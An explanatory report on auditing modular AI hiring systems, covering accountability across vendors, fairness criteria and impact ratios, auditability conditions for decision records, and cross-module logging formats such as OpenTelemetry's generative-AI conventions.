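# Auditing AI decision systems built from several modules: records, fairness tests and tools

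## What a modular AI decision system is and what it means to audit one

A modular AI decision system is a group of separate parts that together produce a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a loan, a benefit or a job. Its owner can replace each part, or module, without rebuilding the rest. A module can be a model, a fixed rule, a data-processing step or a human review. Modules form a pipeline when the output of one becomes the input of another and the chain ends in a decision. Auditing a system means using evidence to assess it against stated criteria and reporting the findings.

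Hiring is a well-documented case. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, put the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at more than 250 and describe hiring systems that combine products from several companies. In a hypothetical but typical case, an applicant uploads a résumé, and a parser the employer bought from one vendor turns it into fields for job titles, dates of employment and qualifications. A second vendor's model uses those fields to score the applicant for the job, and the same vendor's software rejects everyone who scores below a cut-off the employer chose on a settings page. A recruiter then chooses whom to interview from those who passed, with the help of short résumé summaries written by a language model. The AI company that owns the language model hosts it on its own servers.

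A vendor is any organisation that builds or supplies a module, so this pipeline has three vendors. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, in this case the employer. None of these four organisations sees the whole pipeline.

| Module | Who owns it | What the owner can see | What the owner cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé parser | Parsing vendor | The files and the extracted fields | What later modules do with the fields |
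| Scoring model | Scoring vendor | The fields, the model's workings, the scores | The original résumé; whom the recruiter picks |
| Cut-off | Employer sets it; scoring vendor's software applies it | The value and who passed | For the employer, how a score came about |
| Résumé summary | Language-model vendor | The text that came in and the summary that went out | What weight the recruiter gives the summary |
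| Recruiter's choice | Employer | The summary, and the full résumé if the recruiter opens it | The inner workings of every vendor's module |

The applicant sees only the result.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman left paid work to care for a parent, has since found a job, and now applies for another. Her résumé lists her current job in a sidebar, which the parser skips, so the extracted fields show a career break that never ended. The scoring model lowers scores for long breaks, and the employer has raised the cut-off that week because it has many applicants. She is rejected. She would have passed if the parser had read the sidebar, if the model had ignored career breaks, or if the cut-off had stayed where it was the week before, so the rejection can't be attributed to one part of the system alone.

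The question is easier to answer for a single model, because one organisation owns the model, can run the same input again, and is responsible for both the input and the output. In a modular system like this one, the scoring vendor can rerun its model and report that the score was right for the fields it received. The parsing vendor can point to a high overall accuracy, and the employer can say that none of its staff changed the score. All three statements are true, but the applicant still has no answer.

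It is also harder to tell whether a decision was allowed, because the rules mostly govern the decision and seldom the individual modules. A career break can be a proxy for illness or disability, which US law protects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, over this kind of inference, among other things. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused in June to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out on "proxy indicators" of disability such as gaps in employment. Whether the invented employer broke a similar rule depends on what the scoring model did with the gap and whether the gap was real, and different companies hold those two facts.

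Computer ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), drawing on earlier work by Nissenbaum, argues that the problem arises because the most visible cause of a harm is often far from where somebody made the decision that led to it. The visible cause of this rejection is a low score, which resulted partly from a decision, perhaps made by an engineer years earlier, about which résumé layouts the parser should support.

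Splitting a system into modules also changes what people feel responsible for. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), each company tends to take responsibility only for the components it directly controls and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes do not realise that they have created a risk, so the deployer takes on risks it does not know about. It proposes keeping the deployer primarily responsible while giving the others a share of responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

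Modules that each pass a fairness test can still discriminate when connected, so one company can't prevent this by testing only its own module. Suppose the parser makes mistakes equally often in men's and women's résumés, so it passes its vendor's test. The mistakes in men's résumés mostly affect postal addresses, which the scoring model ignores, while those in women's résumés affect employment dates, because more of the women have career breaks and the parser handles breaks badly. The scoring model also passes its own test because it gives equal scores to men and women with equal dates. The pipeline still gives women lower scores because the parser gets more of their dates wrong.

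Sharma and Molamohammadi call this "evaluation convolution" and argue that no single party could see enough of the integrated system to audit it, even if every party cooperated. That seems right about the parties as they stand, but too pessimistic about an auditor who receives records from all of them. In their own recommendations, which include logging the software version and cut-off behind each screening decision, they assume that somebody can combine the information.

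Current practice mostly focuses on the model rather than the whole system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 per cent the full system. They contrast this with aerospace, where auditors check requirements on the whole aircraft system by testing the whole system. Their own search began with 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that treat the joining of parts as a central concern. Even in that set, some audits reported a model's accuracy as the performance of the system.

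The Workday case shows why it matters when nobody has a view of the whole system. In November 2026 the company asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, using different data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that Workday is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". It also says that for the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. These are Workday's arguments, which Judge Lin will hear in March 2027. The last one is a question about records. Without a trace, meaning the linked records of everything that happened in making one decision, the applicant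 and the vendor may both be unable to prove whether a module handled the application.

### Accountability, auditability and audit

Accountability means that someone can establish whether the people behind a system followed the rules and who must answer for a breach. A system is auditable if it yields enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible, and an audit examines that evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for AI agents, programs that act through other software, and concludes that no such system can be accountable without being auditable. In hiring, if the scoring vendor overwrites its model at every update and keeps no old versions, even an excellent auditor the employer appointed tomorrow could learn nothing about last spring's rejections.

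*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses "accountability" in a stronger, legal and political sense, in which those responsible face a judgement with consequences. An audit can supply the grounds for such a judgement but cannot impose one, and many audits have changed nothing.

Several neighbouring activities produce material that an auditor will want, and people often mistake them for audits.

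Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. The employer may have a dashboard that shows the number of applications per hour, the share that pass the cut-off and any module that has stopped responding. Staff could use it to spot a sudden fall in the pass rate. But the dashboard might not record the fields used to produce a particular score or who moved the cut-off. Nian and colleagues find that such tools commonly leave out approvals, retries and hand-overs between components. The tools also lack protection against later changes to the record.

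An explanation gives the reasons for an output in terms a human can follow, for instance that a long career break lowered the score. That helps, but it covers only one module, so the explanation would be the same whether the break was real or a parsing error. It also doesn't show whether the employer may count career breaks at all. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat auditability as separate from explainability and transparency. They say an outsider can check an opaque model against a standard if the documents, data and logs are available, though explanations make this easier.

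A vendor that tests a module before release learns how it behaves on the data the vendor had. The scoring vendor could not have tested its module on this employer's applicants, with this parser's mistakes, or at a cut-off the employer would choose later. The employer's own tests before launch are also limited, because recruiters develop habits and vendors issue updates afterwards. A safeguard might automatically stop the language model from mentioning an applicant's age in a summary, which prevents some harm immediately, but someone still has to be able to find out what the safeguard let through.

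### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine the system, normally in a team separate from the one that built or runs it. They get better access and more cooperation than outsiders. The danger is what Ojewale and colleagues call "audit washing", an audit that gives false assurance. Verma and colleagues add that the results are rarely shared outside the organisation and that the public puts little trust in them.

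In a modular pipeline, internal auditors also have better access only to the parts their own company runs. The employer's internal auditor can read the history of the cut-off and interview the recruiter, but another company supplies the scoring model, and the auditor can examine it only as far as the contract allows.

A hired outside firm can do better if every company in the chain agrees to give it access. Wilson and colleagues (2021), as reported by Davis and colleagues, use the term "collaborative auditor" for an outsider who works with an organisation to obtain information and access. Such an auditor depends on the client for access and usually for the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies at the leading edge of AI, therefore recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that keep a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off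 periods for people who move between industry and audit work. It also recommends that the auditor be free to set the measures and criteria, although a client might prefer a check of its own chosen method. These safeguards seem just as reasonable for a firm that audits hiring software at the vendor's expense.

Regulators, journalists and academics may have to audit a system without the operator's help. ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. Outsiders like ProPublica can choose what to investigate and publish what they find. In the hiring example, researchers could submit matched résumés that differ in one respect, such as a career break, and compare the results. This might show that the pipeline treats career breaks harshly, but it would seldom show which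 module was responsible. Regulators have legal powers that journalists and academics lack, but Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulators have little direct access to the systems and verify compliance mainly through documents and audit reports that come from the companies under scrutiny.

Independence is thus a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues for grading it, partly because the usual test covers only people and money. An auditor with no ties to anyone may still base an opinion on logs that the system's provider could have altered. Deciding early who leads the audit also helps. About two thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed describe several roles sharing the audit, and most often they leave unclear who counts as the auditor and who is responsible for the outcome.

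### From ethical principles to criteria

Organisations often commission audits of "ethical compliance", which for decisions about people usually covers fair treatment, disclosure that software is involved, human review, privacy and a way to appeal. Verma and colleagues trace much of the European vocabulary to a 2019 list of seven requirements by a European Commission expert group. The list includes human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability, and puts "adequate and accessible redress" under accountability.

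A word on such a list needs a more precise definition before anyone can audit it. Davis and colleagues found that their 58 documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, with an average of seven per document, and that some documents used "trust" to cover half a dozen other qualities. Legal language can be just as vague. The EU's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, which Sharma and Molamohammadi note could mean representative of the whole population, of the workforce in an occupation, of the people who actually apply, or of the qualified applicants. A data set could meet the requirement under one of these readings but not another.

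An audit needs criteria, which are requirements precise enough for evidence to show whether the system meets them. "Applicants should know about the software" becomes testable when rewritten as "before the upload, the employer shows each applicant a notice that software will score the résumé, and keeps a dated copy". "A human reviews decisions" might become "a recruiter with authority to change the result opens the full résumé before any rejection goes out". The invented pipeline fails this second criterion because everyone below the cut-off receives a rejection that no recruiter has looked at. Under the vaguer wording, the employer could have passed by pointing to its recruiter.

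Privacy needs the same treatment, since a scoring vendor may use data that the applicant did not provide. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026, alleging that it compiled credit reports on them and used the reports to rank them. A usable privacy criterion would list the sources a module may use. A criterion for appeals would specify who must reply, by when, and with what power to reverse the result.

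The auditor starts with those criteria and checks that the system can supply evidence on each. The auditor then examines the logs, the documentation of the modules and their connections, and the material that only the vendors hold. Next, the auditor measures outcomes for the whole pipeline, looks for the stage at which any disparity arises, and reconstructs the decisions that applicants contest. Published frameworks and software can help. Finally, the auditor writes a report, and repeats the audit when the modules change.

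## Setting the criteria and checking that the system can be audited

An auditor who reads the hiring pipeline's logs before setting the criteria has no basis for judging anything in them right or wrong. For decisions about people, a workable criterion specifies the people it covers, the quantity or rule to check, the threshold, the records that will show whether it has been met, and the person responsible for it.

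Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that before anyone reads a record, the auditor and the organisation must fix the rule and its version, the period, the records and who writes them, and the method for reaching a verdict. Otherwise an employer could look at its results and then pick the months or the threshold at which it passes.

### Two principles turned into criteria

The employer in the invented pipeline has promised to treat applicants fairly and to send no rejection without human review. Its auditor might write the two promises out like this:

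| | Fair treatment | No rejection without human review |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone who applied for an advertised job from January to June 2026, including anyone whose résumé the parser could not read | Everyone to whom the employer sent a rejection in those six months |
| Quantity or rule | The share of each sex and ethnic group invited to interview, divided by the share for the most invited group | A recruiter with authority to reverse the rejection opened the full résumé and entered a decision before the rejection went out |
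| Threshold | 0.8 for every group; below that, the employer must justify the gap | No exceptions |
| Records needed | List of applications, group data, interview invitations, cut-offs and settings in force | Rejection emails, log of opened résumés, reviewer's name, times of review and rejection, dated list of who has authority |
| Who answers | Head of recruitment, who can change the cut-off or suspend the scoring model | Manager responsible for the vacancy |

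Almost every cell specifies a detail that the promise left undefined. For example, one defines the favourable outcome as getting an interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the auditor instead counted everyone who passed the cut-off as selected, the ratio would leave out the recruiter's decisions, which might undo or worsen a gap that the software produced.

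Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, worked through these choices for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion. Some of their criteria suit modular systems particularly well. If a tool has several automated components, the organisation must define what it tested. It must also list the settings a customer can change, say which affect the outcome, and disclose the values used in the test. Without that disclosure, the scoring vendor could report an impact ratio at its default cut-off while the employer rejects people at a much higher one.

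In their scheme, an organisation whose tool has a ratio below 0.8 must explain why the group is at a disadvantage, but the tool does not automatically fail. They also require a party that is accountable for bias and has real influence over changes to the product, although the law explicitly requires only the calculation. That addition seems right, since finding a poor ratio is of little use if nobody who reads it can change the system.

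A criterion covers less than the principle behind it. The pipeline could meet the fairness criterion above and still reject nearly everyone who took time out to care for a relative, because the criterion compares only sexes and ethnic groups, not people with and without career breaks. The auditor can add a criterion for career breaks or state that the audit did not cover them.

"Human review" is harder to define. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most employers told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that many tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO counts a person's involvement as meaningful only if that person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change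 it. California's privacy regulations, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, also require the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output and to analyse it together with other relevant information.

Records can document most of this. A dated list of roles shows who had authority, and training records are some evidence of competence. The log of opened résumés shows whether the recruiter looked at more than the language model's summary. But no log shows whether the recruiter thought about the case. Zhao includes what an approver understood among the things that can't be established even when every record is present, so an auditor who finds a click for every rejection can report only the clicks.

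UK law does not oblige the employer to make this promise either. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator (the ICO) lets employers choose between consistent human involvement and fully automated decisions with legal safeguards. An employer that chose automation would need criteria for the safeguards instead.

### The five conditions

Suppose the employer tries to meet the review criterion by holding every rejection in a queue until a recruiter confirms it. Before auditing this arrangement, it's worth checking whether the evidence could support a verdict. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for this. They wrote them for AI agents, but a hiring pipeline also takes actions that someone may later have to answer for, such as scoring an applicant or sending a rejection.

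An auditor must be able to reconstruct the system's actions from the record. Nian and colleagues measure separately how many of the relevant actions the record includes and how many of the necessary details it keeps for each. If the scoring vendor's log has a line for every applicant but omits the score and the input fields, an auditor can't reconstruct any of the actions, even though they are all logged.

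The log must also cover the whole sequence of events, including retries, approvals and hand-overs. For example, the parser might fail twice on a résumé and then succeed with a fallback method that reads only the main column. A log of only the successful attempt would look normal, and the auditor could not tell from it why the sidebar was missing.

A rule can be checked only if the record contains the fields it depends on. Nian and colleagues limit this condition to structural rules, which a program could check from the record, such as "an approval comes before a rejection". The condition does not cover a rule like "the summary gives a fair picture of the applicant".

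Responsibility is attributable if an auditor can trace an action from the component that performed it to the person who initiated it. For a rejection, the auditor needs a record of the manager who chose the cut-off as well as the software that produced the rejection.

The evidence also needs protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues grade this protection from 0, where anyone with access can alter entries undetected, to 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify them. Protection doesn't help if the record was incomplete or false from the start, and most agent software has no independent source to check the record against. *Hearsay* (2026) examines sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and finds that in all of them, only the software that drives the agent writes the agent's record.

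Each condition can fail while the other four hold, and each supplies one element of the verdict. Nian and colleagues write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*): the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record. For the woman with the career break, and a rule that the head of recruitment must approve every change to a cut-off, the verdict might read as follows:

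- *s*: the software rejected her because her score of 57 was below the cut-off of 60.
- *c*: a manager had raised the cut-off from 55 two days earlier, and the approval request was still open.
- *ν*: violation.
- *r*: the manager who made the change, through the vendor's software that applied it.
- *σ*: grade 1, a log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.

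Without the context, an auditor would see a score of 57, a cut-off of 60 and nothing wrong.

### Auditable for which rules?

It follows that "auditable" is incomplete as a description of a product. Nian and colleagues define it for one run of a system, relative to a set of rules, a record and a list of thresholds. The run is auditable if it reaches the threshold on each of these measures:

- the share of relevant actions in the record
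- the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action
- the share of phases that the record covers
- the amount of activity in the phases it misses, which must stay below a limit
- the share of rules that the record can decide
- the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility
- the grade of protection

The same log can therefore be enough to audit the pipeline against a rule about notices to applicants but useless for auditing it against a rule about human review. A vendor that advertises an "auditable" scoring model tells the employer little unless it names the rules and the thresholds.

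Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so the auditor has to choose them. If an employer sent 5,000 rejections, a 99 per cent threshold for recorded rejections would allow 50 to be missing, and those 50 could include every one that broke the rule. When a rule allows no exceptions, a breach could go undetected unless the records are complete.

### One missing field

The most practical result in *Auditable Agents* is that a log must contain every field needed to check a rule. If one of those fields is missing from every log entry relevant to the rule, the rule is undecidable, meaning that an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the system complied with the rule or violated it. The proof is that a check requires all the fields together, so adding more entries of the same kind does not help.

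The log for the employer's new review queue, for example, records when each rejection left the queue but not who released it. An authorised recruiter, a trainee, or a script clearing the backlog might have done so. The auditor has four rules to check.

| Rule | Fields required | Fields in the log | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant saw a notice about the scoring software before uploading a résumé | Time of notice, time of upload | Both | Yes |
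| An approved version of the model produced the score | Version used, list of approved versions with dates | Both | Yes |
| The head of recruitment approved the cut-off before it took effect | Cut-off, approver, time of approval, time it took effect | All four | Yes |
| A recruiter with authority confirmed the rejection before it went out | Reviewer, time of release, time of rejection | The two times, no reviewer | No |

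The decidability rate is the number of decidable rules divided by the number of all rules, here 3/4. It does not depend on how many entries the log has. Adding a column for the reviewer, together with the list of who has authority, would raise it to 1. The rate does not measure compliance, since a decidable rule may still have been broken, as the cut-off rule was in the woman's case. It also gives every rule the same weight, so an employer could raise it by adding easy rules about notices while the one rule that applicants care about stays undecidable. An auditor should therefore list the undecidable rules by name next to the rate.

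The proposition is too strict in treating every listed field as necessary for any verdict, because an auditor can sometimes prove a breach with fewer. For example, if a rejection went out two seconds after the software calculated the score, no recruiter had read the résumé, and the auditor hardly needs the missing reviewer's name to prove the breach. The auditor does need the reviewer field to show that the employer followed the rule.

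*Brain API* (2026) reports a small comparison of audit records for software that selects a service for an AI agent's request, subject to policy. With an ordinary log from a checker that admits or rejects one proposal at a time, an auditor could answer two of six questions: whether the system admitted the request, and why it rejected each alternative it turned down. The log did not show what else the system had considered or whether a compliant alternative existed. With a record designed for the purpose, the auditor could answer all six. That perfect score is unsurprising because the same researchers designed the record and chose the questions, but an employer might discover gaps like those in the ordinary log only after a complaint.

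Legal duties to keep logs may not fill such gaps. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to allow automatic recording of events, and this duty applies to hiring from 2 December 2027. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records settle a given claim. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe regulators in several jurisdictions converging on logs complete enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's chain of decisions. That is a sensible aim, but engineers designing a log will only know to include the reviewer's name if someone has told them about the review rule, which is another reason to write the criteria first.

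### From one decision to thousands

Nian and colleagues judge individual actions, but the review criterion covers every rejection in six months. Zhao extends the method to claims of this kind, with three possible verdicts: the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

In an invented case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent in a single month. Version 3 of a written policy applies, and it requires prior approval on the firm's authorisation server. For one email, somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that time, contains no approval. That email is enough to contradict the claim. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the relevant hour of the log. The approval may have existed, so the auditor can't call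 this a violation. The auditor records the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

Supporting the claim takes far more work. The auditor needs a complete list of emails from a source the agent does not control, such as the mail gateway, and a matching approval for each one. The employer's auditor must do the same for rejections. If the mail server delivered 5,120 rejections and the review queue released 5,103, then 17 bypassed the queue and would not appear in its log, however well that log is protected. The auditor cannot support the claim until someone explains those 17.

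### How common are the gaps?

There is little evidence on how many systems would meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with their own tool, Agent Audit, which looks for weaknesses in code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, of which the tool rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two thirds concerned functions that accept unchecked input from a language model.

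These are security flaws, which are only a proxy for poor auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. Their argument has some merit, because an attacker who can make a program run arbitrary commands may be able to tamper with its log. But a program can have careless input checks and an excellent log, or the reverse. The scan did not test whether anyone could reconstruct what the agents had done.

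The count may also be too high. In a companion scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the tool reported 680 findings, and its automatic triage marked 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The two scans are not directly comparable, but the second gives reason to doubt that the 617 findings are a "lower bound", as Nian and colleagues call them. None of this provides an estimate for hiring systems, so the employer has to check its own system.

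### Claims that a log cannot settle

*Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) takes a broader approach in its framework for assessing software that analyses students' learning. It treats a system as auditable if people make verifiable claims about it, there is evidence that could back or refute those claims, and an auditor has the means to validate that evidence. The evidence can be documentation, logs or raw sources such as program code and data. The means of validation include monitoring tools, explanations of individual outputs, and a software interface for running tests.

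They tried the framework on Moodle, a widely used open-source learning platform with a feature that predicts which students will drop out of a course. They drew seven claims from Moodle's documentation and related literature and judged three of them auditable. One of the three was that Moodle labels its predictions as the work of AI. This claim was auditable but false, and the documentation was enough to reject it, since the screens include a note about uncertainty but no label saying that AI made the prediction.

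Auditors could not check the claim that the model works equally well for students regardless of location or financial situation. Moodle had published no results by group and no test data, and its evaluation mode discards the individual predictions, so an auditor sees only summary scores. Anyone may read Moodle's source code, but an auditor would also need data about the students to rule out unequal performance.

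Fernsel and colleagues' framework can cover questions about training data, usefulness and fairness that the five conditions do not. It is less exact about logs, because it has no measure of how complete they are and no separate condition for protection against tampering. An auditor could sensibly use the framework's three parts to list the evidence for each criterion, then use the five conditions to test any logs on that list.

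The fairness criterion for the hiring pipeline has the same problem as Moodle's claim. The employer could invite women to interview half as often as men even if every rejection has a complete, signed trace and complies with every rule about individual decisions. An auditor can find this disparity only by comparing groups over many decisions, and for that the record needs information that a trace may lack.

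The audit starts from a list of everyone who applied, including people who gave up halfway or whose file the parser could not open. A list that starts at the scoring model would omit anyone lost earlier. For each application, the record needs an identifier shared by all the modules, the outcome at every module, the vacancy and date, and the cut-off, settings and module versions in force at the time. It also needs the applicant's group, or an explicit "unknown", and the method the employer used to obtain it. Lam and colleagues require organisations to disclose this method and the number of people whose group they do not know.

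Missing demographic data can determine whether an employer passes a fairness test. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 400 say they are women, 400 say they are men and 200 leave the question blank. The employer interviews 80 of the women, 100 of the men and 30 of the rest. Among those who answered, the selection rates are 20 per cent for women and 25 per cent for men, so the impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If all 200 who didn't answer were women, the ratio would fall to 0.73, and if all were men, it would rise to 0.92. Even if the employer has recorded every decision correctly, the auditor can't tell whether it met the 0.8 threshold.

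Collecting group data means storing more personal information. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible, but don't resolve the conflict. In hiring, a recruiter who can see an applicant's ethnicity might also act on it. Keeping the group data in a separate file that only the auditor can link to the outcomes reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

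### The Auditability Card for the hiring pipeline

Nian and colleagues turn their conditions into an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with one question for each condition and a sixth about missing logs. For an agent, the developer can usually fill it in. In the hiring pipeline no vendor can answer for the others, so the employer has to collect the answers. Bengio and colleagues assign a similar duty in systems of several agents, where whoever runs the layer that coordinates them must keep the records coherent. With the review queue in place, the employer's card might look like this:

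| Question | Answer for the hiring pipeline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which relevant actions does the system record? | Extracted fields, scores, cut-off changes, summaries, releases from the queue, rejections and interview invitations | The input to the language model; the employer saves only the finished summary |
| 2. Which phases does the record cover? | Parsing, scoring, cut-off, review and invitation | Failed parsing attempts; whether the recruiter opened the full résumé |
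| 3. Which rules can an auditor check mechanically? | Notice before upload, approved model version, approved cut-off | Human review before rejection |
| 4. What chain of responsibility is available? | The vendor and version of each module; the manager who set the cut-off and the person who approved it | Who released each rejection from the queue |
| 5. What protects the record from changes? | Grade 1 for the cut-off history, which accepts additions only | The queue log is an ordinary database table that administrators can edit, so it has grade 0 |
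| 6. What happens when logs are missing? | The employer can ask the applicant for the résumé and the parsing vendor for a rerun | The vendor deletes uploaded files after 90 days and does not promise to keep old versions of the parser |

The card has no question about group data, so the employer needs to add this information separately. Applicants can state their sex and ethnicity on an optional form, which the employer stores apart from the applications under the same application number. Recruiters cannot see the form, and a fifth of applicants leave it blank.

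## Logging decisions across modules

The employer's Auditability Card lists gaps that no auditor can fill afterwards, such as the parser's failed attempts and the name of whoever released a rejection. To close them, every module has to write a record whenever it handles an application, and each record has to point to the ones it depends on. A record should contain:

- a decision identifier that all the modules share, which the employer creates at the upload
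- the step or steps that supplied the module's input
- the input and output, or references to saved copies of them
- the version of the model, rule or prompt, and the settings in force
- the time
- the actor, whether a piece of software or a person
- any retry, fallback or human override, with the result it replaced

Suppose the employer had done all this before the woman with the career break applied on 4 March 2026, and that its review queue shows the recruiter a summary of each application. The trace of her application, number 1047, might look like this:

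| Step | Input from | Actor and version | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | Applicant | Upload page 12 | Résumé file | 10:02:11 |
| 2. Parsing, first attempt | Step 1 | Parser 5.2, full layout | Error: time limit | 10:02:14 |
| 3. Parsing, second attempt | Step 1 | Parser 5.2, full layout | Error: time limit | 10:02:45 |
| 4. Parsing, fallback | Step 1 | Parser 5.2, main column only | Career break from June 2023, no end date | 10:03:16 |
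| 5. Score | Step 4 | Scoring model 3.1 | 57 | 10:03:18 |
| 6. Cut-off | Step 5 | Scoring vendor's software, setting C-18 (cut-off 60) | Reject, hold for review | 10:03:19 |
| 7. Summary | Step 4 | Language model (dated version), prompt 9 | "Out of work since June 2023" | 10:03:22 |
| 8. Review | Steps 6 and 7 | Recruiter 07 | Rejection confirmed, no override, résumé not opened | 15:41:05 |
| 9. Rejection | Step 8 | Mail server | Email delivered | 15:41:09 |

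The second column is easy to leave out. Nian and colleagues note that records of agent runs show what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer how the steps connect. Here the column shows that the summary came from the parser's fields rather than the résumé. The recruiter saw a low score and a summary that seemed to confirm it, but both came from the same parsing mistake. In a log sorted only by time, the summary would appear after the cut-off and look like a separate check.

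Failed steps need special care because a module that crashes may write nothing. The blog of OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common formats for data about running software, warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Nian and colleagues' measure of how many phases a record covers has the same problem, and they suggest that software mark the start and end of each phase. Programmers often add logging to some modules and forget others, so for AI agents *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes one shared component that writes an entry before each action, after it, and whenever an error occurs. The employer can't install such a component in its vendors' software, but it can require the same three entries in its contracts.

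### Why separate logs do not add up to a trace

Even if every company in the pipeline keeps an excellent log, an auditor may be unable to combine the logs. The parsing vendor might index its entries by the name of the uploaded file, the scoring vendor by its own candidate number, the employer's settings page by vacancy, and the mail server by email address. The auditor would then have to match entries by time. If three people upload a file called "resume.pdf" in the same minute and the parser retries two of them, the auditor can only guess which entries belong to which candidate.

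Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, describes the Fragmented Trace Problem. Machine-learning tools log a model's output, rule engines log the rules they applied, and monitoring tools log system health and data flow. Laws and governance standards prescribe what to record but give no format. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that covers all four areas. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, which records the rule's version, input and result but has no fields for model details, links to other systems or human overrides.

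A shared identifier would let the auditor collect the right entries, but those entries might still not show how one module used another's output. Solozobov's own format therefore has a group of fields for the boundaries between systems. They list the earlier decisions that fed into the current one and whether the module used each as an input, a constraint, an override or context. They also record what the module does when a neighbouring system fails, such as stopping, retrying or carrying on with less. In the woman's case, these fields would show that somebody had set up the pipeline to carry on with a partly read résumé.

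However, an employer could follow the format exactly and still not get a trace. Its ten compulsory fields include an identifier, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the result, but not the inputs or the links to earlier decisions. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail and recommends at least the middle one for high-risk systems, and the fullest for decisions that trigger an alert or a human override. The middle level adds the inputs and their sources, but only the fullest includes the boundary fields. The woman's rejection triggered no alert and nobody overrode it, so at the middle level her record would name the parser as the source of the dates but could omit the fallback. An employer that adopts the format should make the boundary fields compulsory for every decision.

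The rules are stricter when a person makes the decision, because the record must identify that person and give a reason, whatever the level of detail. This requirement alone would have filled the gap in the employer's review-queue log.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry handles much of the technical work of linking records. Software that follows it describes each operation in a timed entry called a span and passes an identifier to the next service, so that spans from different services can be linked.

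The project has also been agreeing on field names for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's name and version, the conversation, the model settings, any error, and the number of tokens (units of text) that went in and came out. Two fields are particularly useful to an auditor, one for the model that the software requested and one for the model that responded. In the examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613". A log with only the requested name would not show which version wrote a summary.

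According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions now also cover searches of stored data, tool use, and connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking AI models to outside software. They include a standard entry for the result of an evaluation, but a separate program has to do the evaluating.

These conventions are unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang found that on 21 August the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. In November the project was still writing about how to apply the conventions. Field names may therefore change, so a deployer that uses them should record which version it followed. Otherwise an auditor who searches two years of logs for one field name could miss half the entries.

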